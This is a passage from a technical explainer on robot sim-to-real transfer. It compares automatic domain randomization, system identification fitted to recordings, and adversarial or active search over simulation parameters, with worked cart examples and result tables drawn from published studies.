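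In each of the ten trials, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard for the hand as solving it. The full scramble took 26 face turns and 17 flips, or 43 successes, and OpenAI counted 22 successes as half the scramble. The best policy averaged 26.8 successes. It reached half in 60 percent of trials and completed the full scramble in 20 percent.

After two weeks of ADR, the policy averaged 3.8 successes, compared with 1.8 for the manual policy after equal training. Neither ever reached half a scramble. The best policy took several months of training and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During those months the team also improved the simulation, the network and ADR itself, so the final result can't be credited to wider ranges alone.

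The percentages are also sensitive to small changes in the ten scores, which were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. One more or one fewer success in the close trials could have put the half-scramble rate anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, and one more success in the trial that scored 42 would have raised the full-scramble rate to 30 percent.

A dispute followed in October 2019, The Next Web reported. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called OpenAI's announcement misleading, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of bad-faith criticism. Much of the argument was about whether a neural network had "solved" the cube when a conventional program had chosen the moves. That question has little bearing on robustness, because the robot's difficult task was handling the cube.

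The sensors matter more, because the success rates of 60 and 20 percent came from trials with a modified cube that measured its own face angles and sent them to the policy by Bluetooth. When the policy relied on cameras for the face angles, its average fell to 12.8 successes, and it completed half the scramble in two of ten trials and the full scramble in none. In its announcement, which has the same title as the paper, OpenAI lists the sensor cube among its prototypes but gives the two success rates without mentioning that they depended on it. OpenAI also calls the system surprisingly robust to disturbances, but the team did not quantify its tests with a rubber glove and tied fingers. Even with the sensor cube and no disturbances, the hand failed to complete half the scramble in four of ten trials, so a policy trained over very wide ranges can still be unreliable under ordinary conditions.

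### What the designer still decides

According to the announcement, ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge". It removes the need to guess how wide each range should be, but the designer's choices still determine where the widening starts, what it covers and when it stops.

| Decision | OpenAI's choice for the policies |
|---|---|
| Which parameters vary | a fixed list, different for the block and the cube |
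| Where each range starts | the calibrated value |
| What counts as a success with the block | an orientation within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target |
| When to widen and when to narrow | at an average of 20 or more, and of 10 or less |
| How far an end moves | 0.02 in rescaled units |
| How far a range may grow | 4.0 in the same units |

The list of parameters is the most important, because ADR can't add one that the designer left out. OpenAI tried to cover missing effects with what it called a random network adversary. At the start of each episode, the software creates a neural network with random weights and mixes its output with the policy's action:

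action sent to the hand = (1 − α) · policy's action + α · random network's action

The policy has full control when α is 0 and none when α is 1. The random network's output depends on the positions of the fingers and the cube, so its disturbances follow a consistent pattern instead of being plain noise. ADR widened the range of α like any other. In simulated tests, random networks prepared the policy better than networks trained to make it fail, and OpenAI attributed this to the random networks' greater diversity.

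The starting simulation also took expert work. Before training on the cube, the team added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and recalibrated the joints. On a simplified cube with two turning faces, these changes raised the average over ten real trials from 4.8 to 14.3 face turns.

A less conspicuous choice is the formula that sets each parameter's units, which determines how quickly that kind of variation enters training. OpenAI used the same step, 0.02, for every parameter, but the formulas convert each parameter's internal value λ into a physical quantity differently. For sliding friction, the formula multiplies the calibrated value by e^λ, so one step changes friction by about 2 percent. For the size of the cube, it multiplies by e^(0.15λ), so one step changes the size by only 0.3 percent. The cap of 4.0 on λ would let friction grow to about 55 times its calibrated value but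 the size to only 1.8 times.

The thresholds set how well the policy must perform. Raising the upper one from 20 to 40 successes would stop the ranges from widening until the policy was much more reliable at their ends. The same amount of training would then produce narrower ranges and, presumably, a policy that works better inside them.

### What the policy can master and what the job requires

By the end of training, the block-turning policy had much wider ranges than anyone had set by hand:

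| Parameter | Manual range, 2018 | Range at the end of ADR training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | 5 percent either way | 4.6 to 6.4 cm, or about 16 percent either way |
| Mass of the block | 0.5 to 1.5 times standard | 23 to 179 grams, almost an eightfold spread |
| Gravity | small random shifts, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² | 6 to 14 m/s² |

Gravity on the Earth's surface stays close to 9.8 m/s², and nobody plans to run the hand where it is 6 or 14. The gravity range grew because the policy could handle more variation, which may have helped by making the policy less dependent on exact forces. The block size range ends at 6.4 centimetres, so it excludes a 6.5-centimetre block. If a customer needed that size, the algorithm would not have taken the requirement into account.

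The cart from the worked example shows the problem in numbers. Under a gain of k, its error is multiplied by a − k at every step. Suppose that the policy passes the test whenever |a − k| is at most 0.8, and that calibration on one particular cart gives a = 1. If ADR widens the range equally on both sides, k stays at 1 and the range grows until it reaches 0.2 to 1.8. A gain of 1.6 would meet the same standard over the designer's original range of 0.8 to 2.4, but ADR would not find it from this starting point. ADR's range includes carts with a = 0.3, which the designer did not ask for, and leaves out those with a = 2.2, which the designer wanted to cover. Both ranges are 1.6 wide, so they have the same entropy, which measures how much variation a policy handles but not whether the job involves that variation.

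An automatic range has one advantage over a hand-written one: it reflects a test result. A manual friction range of 0.7 to 1.3 means only that training included those values. When ADR lowers the limit to 0.7, the policy has just averaged at least 20 successes at the previous limit, one step above 0.7. ADR can also test a finished policy. To obtain the entropy for manual training in the comparison above, OpenAI froze the policy trained on manual ranges and let ADR widen the ranges until they stopped changing. The resulting limits show what the policy tolerates in simulation, and a designer could compare them with the conditions expected in use.

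These tests can miss failures, however, because each one fixes a single parameter at an extreme and draws the rest at random. The chance that three particular other parameters all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand, so a list of 240 results usually contains no such case. The average can also hide complete failures, since a policy that scores 40 in half its episodes and 0 in the other half still passes.

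### DeXtreme

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) at NVIDIA repeated the block-turning task with a four-fingered hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. They tracked the block with cameras alone and trained their best policies in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Their version of ADR keeps the basic procedure but gives each parameter its own step size, which requires more tuning but makes training more stable. It also starts with ranges instead of single values and lets the designer set a hard minimum and maximum for each range.

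| Parameter | Starting range | Range after training |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the block, relative to standard | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Friction of the hand, relative to standard | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Motor effort, relative to standard | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Chance that an action arrives late | 0 to 5 percent | 0 to 31 percent |
| Mass of the block, relative to standard | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

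In the last column, the mass range is unchanged because the team's software could not vary masses during training, not because the policy had reached its limit. The upper end for motor effort more than doubled, while the lower end stayed at 0.9. The policy may have been unable to manage with weaker motors, or a preset minimum may have stopped the range there. The published numbers fit both explanations, so even a range found by an algorithm needs notes on why it ends where it does.

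The comparison with manual ranges is fairer than OpenAI's, because the team had tuned the manual ranges for the same hand. The team ran three sets of ten trials with each type of policy, on different days. ADR policies averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes in a row, and manual ones 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. The manual policies tended to leave the block stuck in certain positions, while the ADR policies could work it free. The ADR policies also trained longer, 60 hours against 34, although the manual training had roughly levelled off by then. Together with OpenAI's equal-time result, this is fairly strong evidence that ADR improves transfer for this task, even compared with carefully tuned manual ranges.

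Handa and colleagues also acknowledge that ADR treats each parameter separately, so the result can depend on which ranges widen first, and ADR may improve tolerance to one parameter while reducing tolerance to another. The made-up example with friction and mass shows how this can happen. To reduce the problem, the team ran a separate copy of ADR on each of its eight processors, so that the policy trained on several sets of extremes. Policies trained with the same ranges but different random starting points still behaved quite differently on the real hand. The team suspects that many policies do equally well in simulation and that even extreme randomization does not determine which of them training produces.

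The policies also differed in ways that a list of ranges doesn't show. The ADR policies often closed their fingers around the block, which hid its letters from the cameras and made its position harder to estimate. The manual policy moved a little more smoothly.

### Setting a success rate instead

ADR uses data slowly because each test episode informs a decision about only one end of one range. With 17 parameters there are 34 ends, and at OpenAI's setting of 240 results per decision, moving every end once takes at least 8,160 test episodes. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed a method called DORAEMON that can learn about all the parameters from every episode. It looks for the broadest distribution in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

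maximize the entropy of the distribution, subject to: probability of success ≥ α

This α is a success rate chosen by the designer, not the mixing weight of the random network. After each batch of training, the software considers slightly broader distributions and estimates how often the policy would succeed under each by reweighting the episodes it already has. For example, an episode in a slippery world counts double if such worlds would be twice as common under the new distribution. A limit on the size of each change keeps these estimates usable. If the success rate falls below α, the software moves to a nearby distribution where the policy succeeds more often.

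The designer must first define success, which can be as simple as pushing a box to within 3 centimetres of its target. This makes the method closer to an engineering specification than a table of ranges is, because the designer specifies what counts as good enough and how often it must happen. It also makes the trade-off between breadth and performance explicit. When Tiboni and colleagues lowered the return that counted as success for a simulated hopping robot, the distribution became broader and typical performance dropped towards the new threshold. The algorithm still chooses the conditions, within outer limits that the designer sets for each parameter.

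A range that meets a required success rate over the whole distribution can include conditions where the policy always fails, whereas ADR tests performance at the ends of the range. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate their method with a cart that must hold its position on a frictionless slope. The motor can do this only if the sine of the slope's angle is at most the motor's maximum force divided by the cart's weight. If the maximum force is half the weight, the steepest slope on which the cart can hold its position is 30 degrees in either direction. Suppose that the policy succeeds on every slope up to that limit, that all angles in the range are equally likely, and that the required success rate, α, is 0.5. The range can then extend to 60 degrees either way, but half the slopes in it are too steep for the motor, so it should not be read as a range of safe slopes. ADR would stop near 30 degrees,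 where the cart starts to slide.

Tiboni and colleagues nevertheless chose 0.5 for their experiments. In simulation, stricter values kept the distribution narrow, and the policies generalized less well. They then tested the method on a real robot arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass. They randomized 17 parameters in training and made 30 attempts with each method.

| Training | Successful pushes out of 30 | Average distance from the target |
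|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0 | 23.3 cm |
| ADR | 8 | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 18 | 2.7 cm |

None of the ten policies trained on the fixed, full ranges learned anything useful, which supports starting with small ranges, as both automatic methods do. The gap between 18 and 8 successes is large enough to take seriously, but it reflects Tiboni and colleagues' own implementation of ADR and a limited amount of training. They attribute ADR's weaker result to slow widening, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

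### Use in 2025 and 2026

Some later work keeps the gradual start but has the designer choose the limits again. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to assemble connectors, lift a cube and place it in a box. Randomization begins only after the policy has reached a set success rate in the unvaried simulation. The ranges then widen with the number of episodes, towards limits fixed in advance. This avoids much of the difficulty of learning under wide ranges from the start. It also guarantees that training moves towards the conditions the designer chose, though not that the policy will master them.

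In October 2026, *Physical AI* described ADR as automating part of the design of a randomization distribution, which is more accurate than OpenAI's original description. Many current projects don't automate even that part. Baik and Lee trained their household robot on fixed distributions, including a standard deviation of 10 percent in the settings of its joint controllers, and the humanoid projects that share friction limits also publish fixed numbers. The ranges ADR produces are harder to share because they depend on a particular policy, its thresholds and how long it trained. Another team would therefore have to run the algorithm again to find out what its own robot's policy can handle.

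## The case for measuring the robot first

ADR and hand-set wide ranges both train a policy on many simulated robots so that it can handle one real robot. Other roboticists prefer to start with system identification, which means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match. They then randomize only what the measurements leave uncertain. If the designer of the cart's controller had measured the cart first and found a = 1, the controller would not have had to overshoot.

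### A quadruped trained with fixed physics

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) trained walking policies for Unitree's four-legged Laikago robot without randomizing its physics, and the policies worked on the real robot without further adjustment. An earlier project had trained similar gaits for the same robot model with randomization, but its policies still needed adjustment on the real robot.

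The team then made conditions steadily worse until each policy could no longer keep the robot upright for ten seconds. On the real robot, the trotting policy carried an extra 10 kilograms and tolerated an added delay of 16 milliseconds, close to its limits in simulation. Slopes were harder: it managed 11 degrees uphill in simulation but only 4 on the robot. These margins are much larger than the errors that the team expected in its simulator. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5 percent, and the control software usually causes a delay of less than 4 milliseconds. A policy that already tolerates four times the real delay has little to gain from training on more of it. (The training was not entirely free of variation, since the learning algorithm adds random noise to the actions, and this may account for some of the tolerance.)

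Xie and colleagues copied two of the earlier project's design choices to find out why it had struggled. One set of policies had no estimate of the body's velocity, and another used stiff motor control, which pulls each joint hard towards its target angle. They trained both sets with fixed physics and again with randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay. The table gives the limits in simulation, averaged over three policies of each kind.

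| Largest tolerated | Pace without velocity, fixed physics | Pace without velocity, randomized | Stiff trot, fixed physics | Stiff trot, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load (kg) | 18 ± 0 | 9 ± 4 | 18 ± 12 | 8 ± 1 |
| Delay (ms) | 12 ± 2 | 38 ± 2 | 17 ± 4 | 41 ± 1 |
| Sideways push (N) | 22 ± 0 | 13 ± 5 | 18 ± 6 | 12 ± 8 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 4 ± 0 | 4 ± 1 | 10 ± 0 | 12 ± 1 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 7 ± 0 | 9 ± 1 | 5 ± 3 | 1 ± 0 |

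Randomization more than doubled the tolerance to delay. It mostly did not help elsewhere, and the tolerated load fell even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that the policies became unnecessarily tolerant of delay and performed worse in other respects as a result. Each column covers three policies, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. All four kinds of policy failed on the real robot, so randomization did not make up for a poor design, but the comparison also provides little evidence about how randomization affects a good one.

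Two further tests used the design that worked. Randomizing all four parameters lowered the trot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Randomizing only the delay, between 0 and 20 milliseconds, raised the longest tolerable delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. The team concludes that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. It advises designers to test in simulation which parameters a policy is sensitive to, and to randomize those parameters only if the simulator may be seriously wrong about them.

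A result on one robot is enough to refute the claim that walking policies always need randomized physics, but it is weaker evidence that randomization usually does harm. The team tested one policy per gait on the real robot, at moderate speeds, and did not report tests of ground friction. They also say that the Minitaur, whose control loop has a significant delay, and ANYmal, whose motors are hard to model, needed more than this robot did. Running and jumping would probably widen the sim-to-real gap too.

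### Fitting a distribution to the robot's behaviour

The Laikago team could rely on the manufacturer's figures, but nobody publishes the damping of a rope or the friction of a particular drawer. Several methods therefore estimate such values from recordings of the robot.

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, a method that alternates between simulation and the real robot. It trains a policy on an initial distribution of simulation parameters, then runs that policy three times on the robot and in thousands of simulations with different parameters. SimOpt shifts the distribution towards the parameters whose simulated motion best matches the real recordings. It limits the size of each shift because the current policy may behave poorly under very different physics. Training then resumes on the new distribution.

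In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two rounds of fitting it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Another arm opened a drawer in all 20 attempts after a single round. For the drawer, the fit moved the handle's friction from 0.001 to 2.13, three standard deviations from the initial guess, so a range centred on that guess would have needed to be very wide to include the final value. However, the team compared SimOpt with wide randomization only in simulation.

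*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) works backward from motion to simulator parameters. It simulates many parameter settings and trains a network to estimate the settings from a summary of the resulting motion. Given a recording from the robot, the network returns a probability distribution over the parameters, which can have several peaks. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one could explain the same motion. Separate ranges for length and mass, wide enough to cover both, would also have included long, heavy poles, which the recording made unlikely.

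Ramos and colleagues also compared two tasks with uncertain friction. A simulated arm that could keep pushing an object did well after training on the whole friction range from 0.1 to 1.0. An arm that had to send a puck to its target in one push did very poorly with the same range, and better with the fitted distribution. Measurement therefore helps more when the robot cannot correct itself. The "real" recordings in these tests came from simulations too.

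### One fit, step by step

Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, fit a distribution to a recording made in advance, so the robot does not have to run half-trained policies. The recording can even come from a person moving the arm by hand. (Tiboni later led the work on DORAEMON.) DROPO works as follows:

1. Guess a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, and draw many sets of values from them.
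2. For each moment in the recording, put the simulator into the recorded state, repeat the recorded action with every set of values, and note the outcomes.
3. Compute the mean and variance of these outcomes, and add an allowance ε for sensor noise to the variance.
4. Calculate how probable this makes the outcome that the real robot produced.
5. Combine the results for the whole recording, adjust the means and standard deviations to make it more probable, and repeat.

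The cart has only one parameter, so the calculation fits on paper. Suppose that an engineer places the cart at an error of 1, applies no correction and records the next error. Five attempts give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Without a correction the next error is simply a, plus sensor noise, to which the engineer assigns a variance of ε = 0.01. If a has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted variance is v = σ² + 0.01. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood of the five readings x′ is

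score = −½ · Σ [ log v + (x′ − μ)² / v ]

A higher score is better. The first term lowers the score when predictions are vague, and the second when readings fall far from the mean.

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.46 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 6.5 |

The first row has the mean and standard deviation of the designer's original range, 0.8 to 2.4. The third row is the best possible fit. The sensor accounts for half of the readings' variance of 0.02, and the fit attributes the rest to a. DROPO cuts off its distributions two standard deviations from the mean, which here gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

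The width of the range depends on how noisy the engineer believes the sensor is. With ε = 0.02, noise would explain all the variation, σ would be 0, and the method would reduce to ordinary system identification. With ε = 0, the range would widen to about 0.72 to 1.28. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the average simulated motion stops getting noticeably closer to the recording.

The DROPO paper also tests a simulator with an error the fit cannot correct. It sets the torso of a simulated one-legged hopper 1 kilogram too light and lets DROPO adjust only the other three masses. No single set of masses could reproduce the recorded motion, so the fit gave the three masses standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kilograms. Policies trained on this distribution hopped almost as well in the correct simulation as a policy trained there. DROID, an earlier method that tends to settle on single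 values, did much worse.

On a real arm, DROPO used 13 seconds of hand-guided motion to fit the properties of a box with steel bolts hidden on one side. The resulting policies pushed the box closer to its target than policies from DROID, BayesSim or arbitrary uniform ranges, at best to within 2 centimetres. But the fitted standard deviation of the mass was only about a tenth of a gram for a box of about a kilogram, so DROPO's advantage there presumably came from better central values and not from randomization. One coordinate of the fitted centre of mass also lay right at the edge of the interval the designer had allowed, so that limit still affected the result.

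### Comparing the methods

In *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2023) compared SimOpt, DROID, DROPO and BayRn, which directly optimizes performance on the target robot. They used four simulated robots, from the hopper to a humanoid with 30 unknown parameters, and limited each method to about ten seconds of data. In some tests they added sensor noise, and in others they set several parameters 20 percent too low and left them out of the fit.

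DROPO had the highest average return and often needed only one recording of 200 steps. SimOpt solved all four tasks when the simulator had no hidden errors, but it did poorly on the humanoid under noise and hidden errors. One bad policy midway produced uninformative data, and later rounds did not recover. DROID replays a whole recording without correcting the simulated robot's state, so if the simulated robot falls over early, the rest of the comparison means little.

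All three of DROPO's inventors took part in the benchmark, which leaves out BayesSim and has no real robots. DROPO also took more computing time and tuning, and it requires the robot's complete state at every step, which is impossible to obtain for a soft robot whose whole body bends. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for such robots that sets the state only at the beginning and replays all the actions from there.

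### When a fit converges on the true robot

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, fits like DROPO's improve as the recording grows: the fitted mean approaches the robot's true parameters, and the fitted spread approaches zero. In the ideal case, measurement therefore removes the need for randomization. For a cart with a constant a, the variance of the readings would settle at the sensor's 0.01, and the fitted σ would approach zero.

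Two of the conditions matter most in practice. The first is that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real robot exactly, which Chen and colleagues also assumed when they analyzed uniform ranges. If no setting does, the fit approaches whichever distribution best explains the recording, and its width may reflect defects in the simulator, as with the hopper.

The second condition is that the recording contains enough information to identify the true parameters. A box that never moves gives no information about its friction. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the fit approaches a set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Some of these are narrow and wrong, and maximizing the likelihood does not favor the wide ones. A narrow fitted range is therefore evidence of a precise measurement only if the recorded motion depended on that parameter. The theorems also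 concern the limit of an infinitely long recording, so they do not establish how good a fit is after 13 seconds.

### Choosing motions that reveal the parameters

The second condition suggests moving the robot in ways that reveal its parameters. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, using a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, carrying a 4.7-kilogram load, about a third of its own weight. They first recorded ordinary movements and searched for the body mass, balance and motor properties that best reproduced them. They then used the fitted simulator to choose commands with high Fisher information, a measure of how strongly small changes in the parameters would alter the recorded motion. The robot carried out these commands, moving faster and jumping more, and the team fitted the parameters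 again.

The table compares the errors of the resulting policies on real robots. The errors are scaled so that a policy trained with the standard model of the robot and moderate randomization has an error of 1.00.

| Task | Standard model, wider ranges | Fitted to ordinary movements | Fitted to chosen movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
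| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilt the body on command | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Follow speed commands (humanoid) | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

Wider ranges made the jumps much less accurate, plausibly because the robot cannot correct its movement in the air. They helped with tilting, where the first fit achieved little, probably because ordinary movements had provided too little information about the relevant parameters. The paper's headline improvement of 42 to 63 percent covers the first three tasks, while the improvement for tilting was 27 percent. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, had only the first kind of fit, since deliberately inducing informative movements is riskier with a robot that falls easily.

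The fitted policies kept the same moderate randomization as the standard one, so the results support measuring first and randomizing modestly, not giving up randomization. Because Sobanbabu and colleagues did not try wide ranges around the fitted values, we can't separate the harm from wide ranges from the harm from centring them on the wrong values.

### Dividing a budget between measurement and width

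Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, varied measurement and randomization separately. A simulated pendulum stood in for the robot. Its hidden mass was 2.0 and its hidden length 1.5, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. They fitted the two values to between 0 and 50 noisy recordings of random movements, then trained policies on the estimate alone or on ranges of up to 50 percent either side of it. They repeated each combination ten times. Returns are negative, and closer to zero is better.

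| Recordings | Values used in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | 50 percent either side of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters | −749 |
| 5 | the estimate | about −420 |
| 10 | the estimate | −344 |
| 50 | the estimate | −337 |

Ten recordings of the robot removed most of the loss. The range from 0.3 to 3.0 hardly helped, even though it contained the true values. Once any recordings were available, the best randomization width was zero. Randomizing by 20 percent either side of the estimates lowered return by 18 to 35 points, and randomizing by 50 percent lowered it by 165 to 198. The estimates did not have to be exact. Even after 50 recordings, their average error was more than half that of the initial guess.

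These conditions favour measurement because only two parameters were unknown and the simulator could represent the "robot" perfectly. The widest ranges may also have needed more training than the fixed 75,000 steps. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge both points and limit their conclusion to parameters that can be identified from a recording. When the initial guess was further from the truth and no recordings were available, some randomization did help.

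### A range for one machine on one day

A fitted range has a different meaning from a hand-set one. The designer's original range, 0.8 to 2.4, described the carts that the controller should handle. The fitted range, 0.8 to 1.2, describes how accurately five readings determined *a* for one cart. A better sensor or more readings would shrink the fitted range without changing the cart's job. An operator who read it as a list of permitted conditions would mistake measurement error for a requirement.

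A parameter's randomization range may not reflect the error in that parameter. In the hopper experiment, the fitted means of the three masses were wrong by about 0.5 to 0.8 kilograms because they compensated for the torso. They produced a good policy but were poor estimates of what the legs weighed.

Measurement also cannot narrow variation that is part of the task. A delivery robot's parcels will differ in weight, and a friction coefficient measured on the laboratory floor applies only to that floor. The Go2's fitted mass and balance include its 4.7-kilogram load, so they would be wrong without it. Xie and colleagues draw a related distinction for rough ground, accepting that policies with memory need varied terrain in training but pointing out that this varies the surroundings and not the robot. A designer who measures first therefore still has to choose ranges for loads and floors, and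 those ranges do specify what the policy must handle.

### Wear, repairs and missing parameters

Supporters of wide ranges reply that the robot changes over time. Temperature, humidity and wear all affect it, as Tiboni and colleagues note in their benchmark, and a repair can change it suddenly. OpenAI's block-turning policy from 2018, trained with moderate ranges centred on calibrated values, did much worse once the hand had been modified. None of the experiments in this section followed a robot through months of use or a change of parts after the simulator had been fitted to it.

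For the cart, the narrow fitted range leads to a gain of 1.0, which removes the error in one step when a = 1. If a repair changed a to 2.2, the same gain would make the error grow by 20 percent at every step, while the original gain of 1.6 would still shrink it to 60 percent of its previous size. The narrow range is therefore the better choice if someone measures the cart again after every repair, but it is dangerous otherwise.

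Measuring a robot again also means retraining its policy. SimOpt needed only 7 to 22 minutes of training per round, but on 64 graphics processors. Figure, by contrast, ran a single policy on ten humanoids. A compromise would be to measure several robots of different ages and set the range to match the differences among them. This range would describe a fleet instead of one machine, but it would require many more recordings.

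The other objection is that some effects have no parameter in the simulator. Engineers can add one if they know about the effect. Sobanbabu and colleagues did so for motors that deliver less torque than commanded when the command is large. Modelling this separately for each type of joint reduced the error in the forward jump by 45 percent, while the cruder correction of scaling all torques by a constant increased it by 30 percent. For effects that nobody has thought of, generic disturbances, like those that helped OpenAI's hand, have a better record than measurement. Rizvi and Tomar cite a similar result by Valassakis and colleagues, who found that random forces in training competed well with adaptation on the robot when the simulator was structurally wrong. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide ranges to be most useful in that situation, which they could not test with their pendulum.

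## The case for letting a search choose the simulations

Once designers have set limits, by judgement or measurement, they usually draw values uniformly between them. Some researchers think this wastes much of the training. Mehta and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly. They varied only the strength of its main engine, from 8 to 20, where 13 is standard. Above 12, even a policy trained only on the standard engine solved the task, so two-thirds of the uniform draws went to cases that needed no extra practice. A policy trained only on the weak engines that made landing difficult, with strengths from 8 to 11, landed better over the whole range than a policy trained on all of it.

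A person can find the difficult region by testing when there is one parameter, but not when there are dozens, so these researchers use algorithms to search for the simulations that matter. The algorithms differ in their criteria for which simulations matter.

### Worst cases

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train on the simulations where the policy currently does worst:

maximize over π: E[ J(π, ξ) | J(π, ξ) ≤ q ]

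Here q is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of the simulations. Setting ε to 1 gives ordinary domain randomization, and as ε shrinks towards 0, the method approaches the worst-case designs of robust control. In each round of training, the software draws 240 simulations and runs the policy once in each. With ε = 0.1, it updates the policy on only the 24 attempts with the lowest returns. The first 100 rounds use all 240 attempts, because the policy also needs promising ones to learn from and training is unstable if it starts with only the worst.

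Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, its joint damping and inertia, and the ground friction. A return above about 2,500 means the hopper moves forward for the whole episode without falling.

| Simulations used for training | Average return | Return at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One, with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
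| All draws (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on only the worst tenth of the draws, instead of all of them, lowers the average return by 5 percent but more than doubles the return at the 10th percentile, which is roughly the difference between a hopper that falls and one that doesn't. Training on the worst half gave no such benefit, and training on the worst twentieth did worse than the worst tenth on both measures, so ε, the fraction of draws used, needs tuning too.

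EPOpt can find worst cases only among listed parameters. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can list every way in which a simulation differs from reality, but that such differences act on the robot like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. They therefore train a second network, the adversary, to push the robot at fixed points such as its feet. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed:

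maximize over π, minimize over ν: E[ return of π while ν applies forces ]

The two networks, π and ν, take turns learning, and each stays fixed while the other learns. Some of the resulting pushes are easy to interpret. For example, when the hopper's foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the foot's grip.

Pinto and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that applied forces, keeping masses and friction at standard values, then changed both in testing. These policies performed much better than conventionally trained ones, which supports the idea that applying forces during training can substitute for varying physical parameters. However, the conventional policies had trained without disturbances, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained adversary is better than random pushes. In OpenAI's simulated tests, random disturbances worked better than a trained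 adversary.

The adversary's strength also has to be set carefully. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from succeeding. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the robot's policy, which produces overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

### Informative cases

Mehta and colleagues look instead for settings that change the policy's behaviour. Their method, active domain randomization, needs a reference simulation, usually the one with default parameters, and works as follows:

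1. A group of 10 or 15 small networks proposes parameter settings. A penalty for similarity keeps their proposals varied.
2. The policy attempts the task in each proposed simulation and in the reference simulation.
3. Another network, the discriminator, estimates from each recorded attempt whether it came from the reference.
4. The proposing networks earn more reward when the discriminator recognizes their simulations easily.
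5. The policy trains on the proposed simulations, and the discriminator trains on both kinds of recording.

As the policy improves in a difficult setting, its behaviour there becomes more like its behaviour in the reference, so the reward for proposing that setting falls and the search moves on. In the landing task, the proposals were roughly uniform for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines and later on weak ones. The final policy did nearly as well as the one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11, although no one had specified the difficult region for the search.

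In a second simulated task, an arm pushed a puck. Friction and damping ranged from 67 to 100 percent of their defaults in training and went as low as 50 percent in testing, where the puck slides further. Active domain randomization beat uniform sampling in all but one test region. On the most slippery pucks, the uniformly trained policy got worse as training continued, presumably because easy cases kept overwriting what it had learned from the few difficult ones.

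The team also tested two tasks on small real arms, reaching for a target and pushing a puck. They varied motor torque or puck friction, and five policies from each method attempted 25 goals each under every condition. Average performance was similar to or better than with uniform sampling, and the results varied less. This is decent evidence for more consistent transfer, but the tasks were simple and involved at most eight randomized parameters.

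Unusual behaviour can also mean that a setting is hopeless. In the first landing experiments, the range of engine strengths started at 6. The search concentrated on the weakest engines, with which the spacecraft always hit the ground too fast, and the policy learned nothing useful. Mehta and colleagues noticed this and raised the lower limit to 8 by hand. They count this as a benefit of the search because it exposed a bad range before anyone tried the policy on a robot.

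### Difficult but solvable cases

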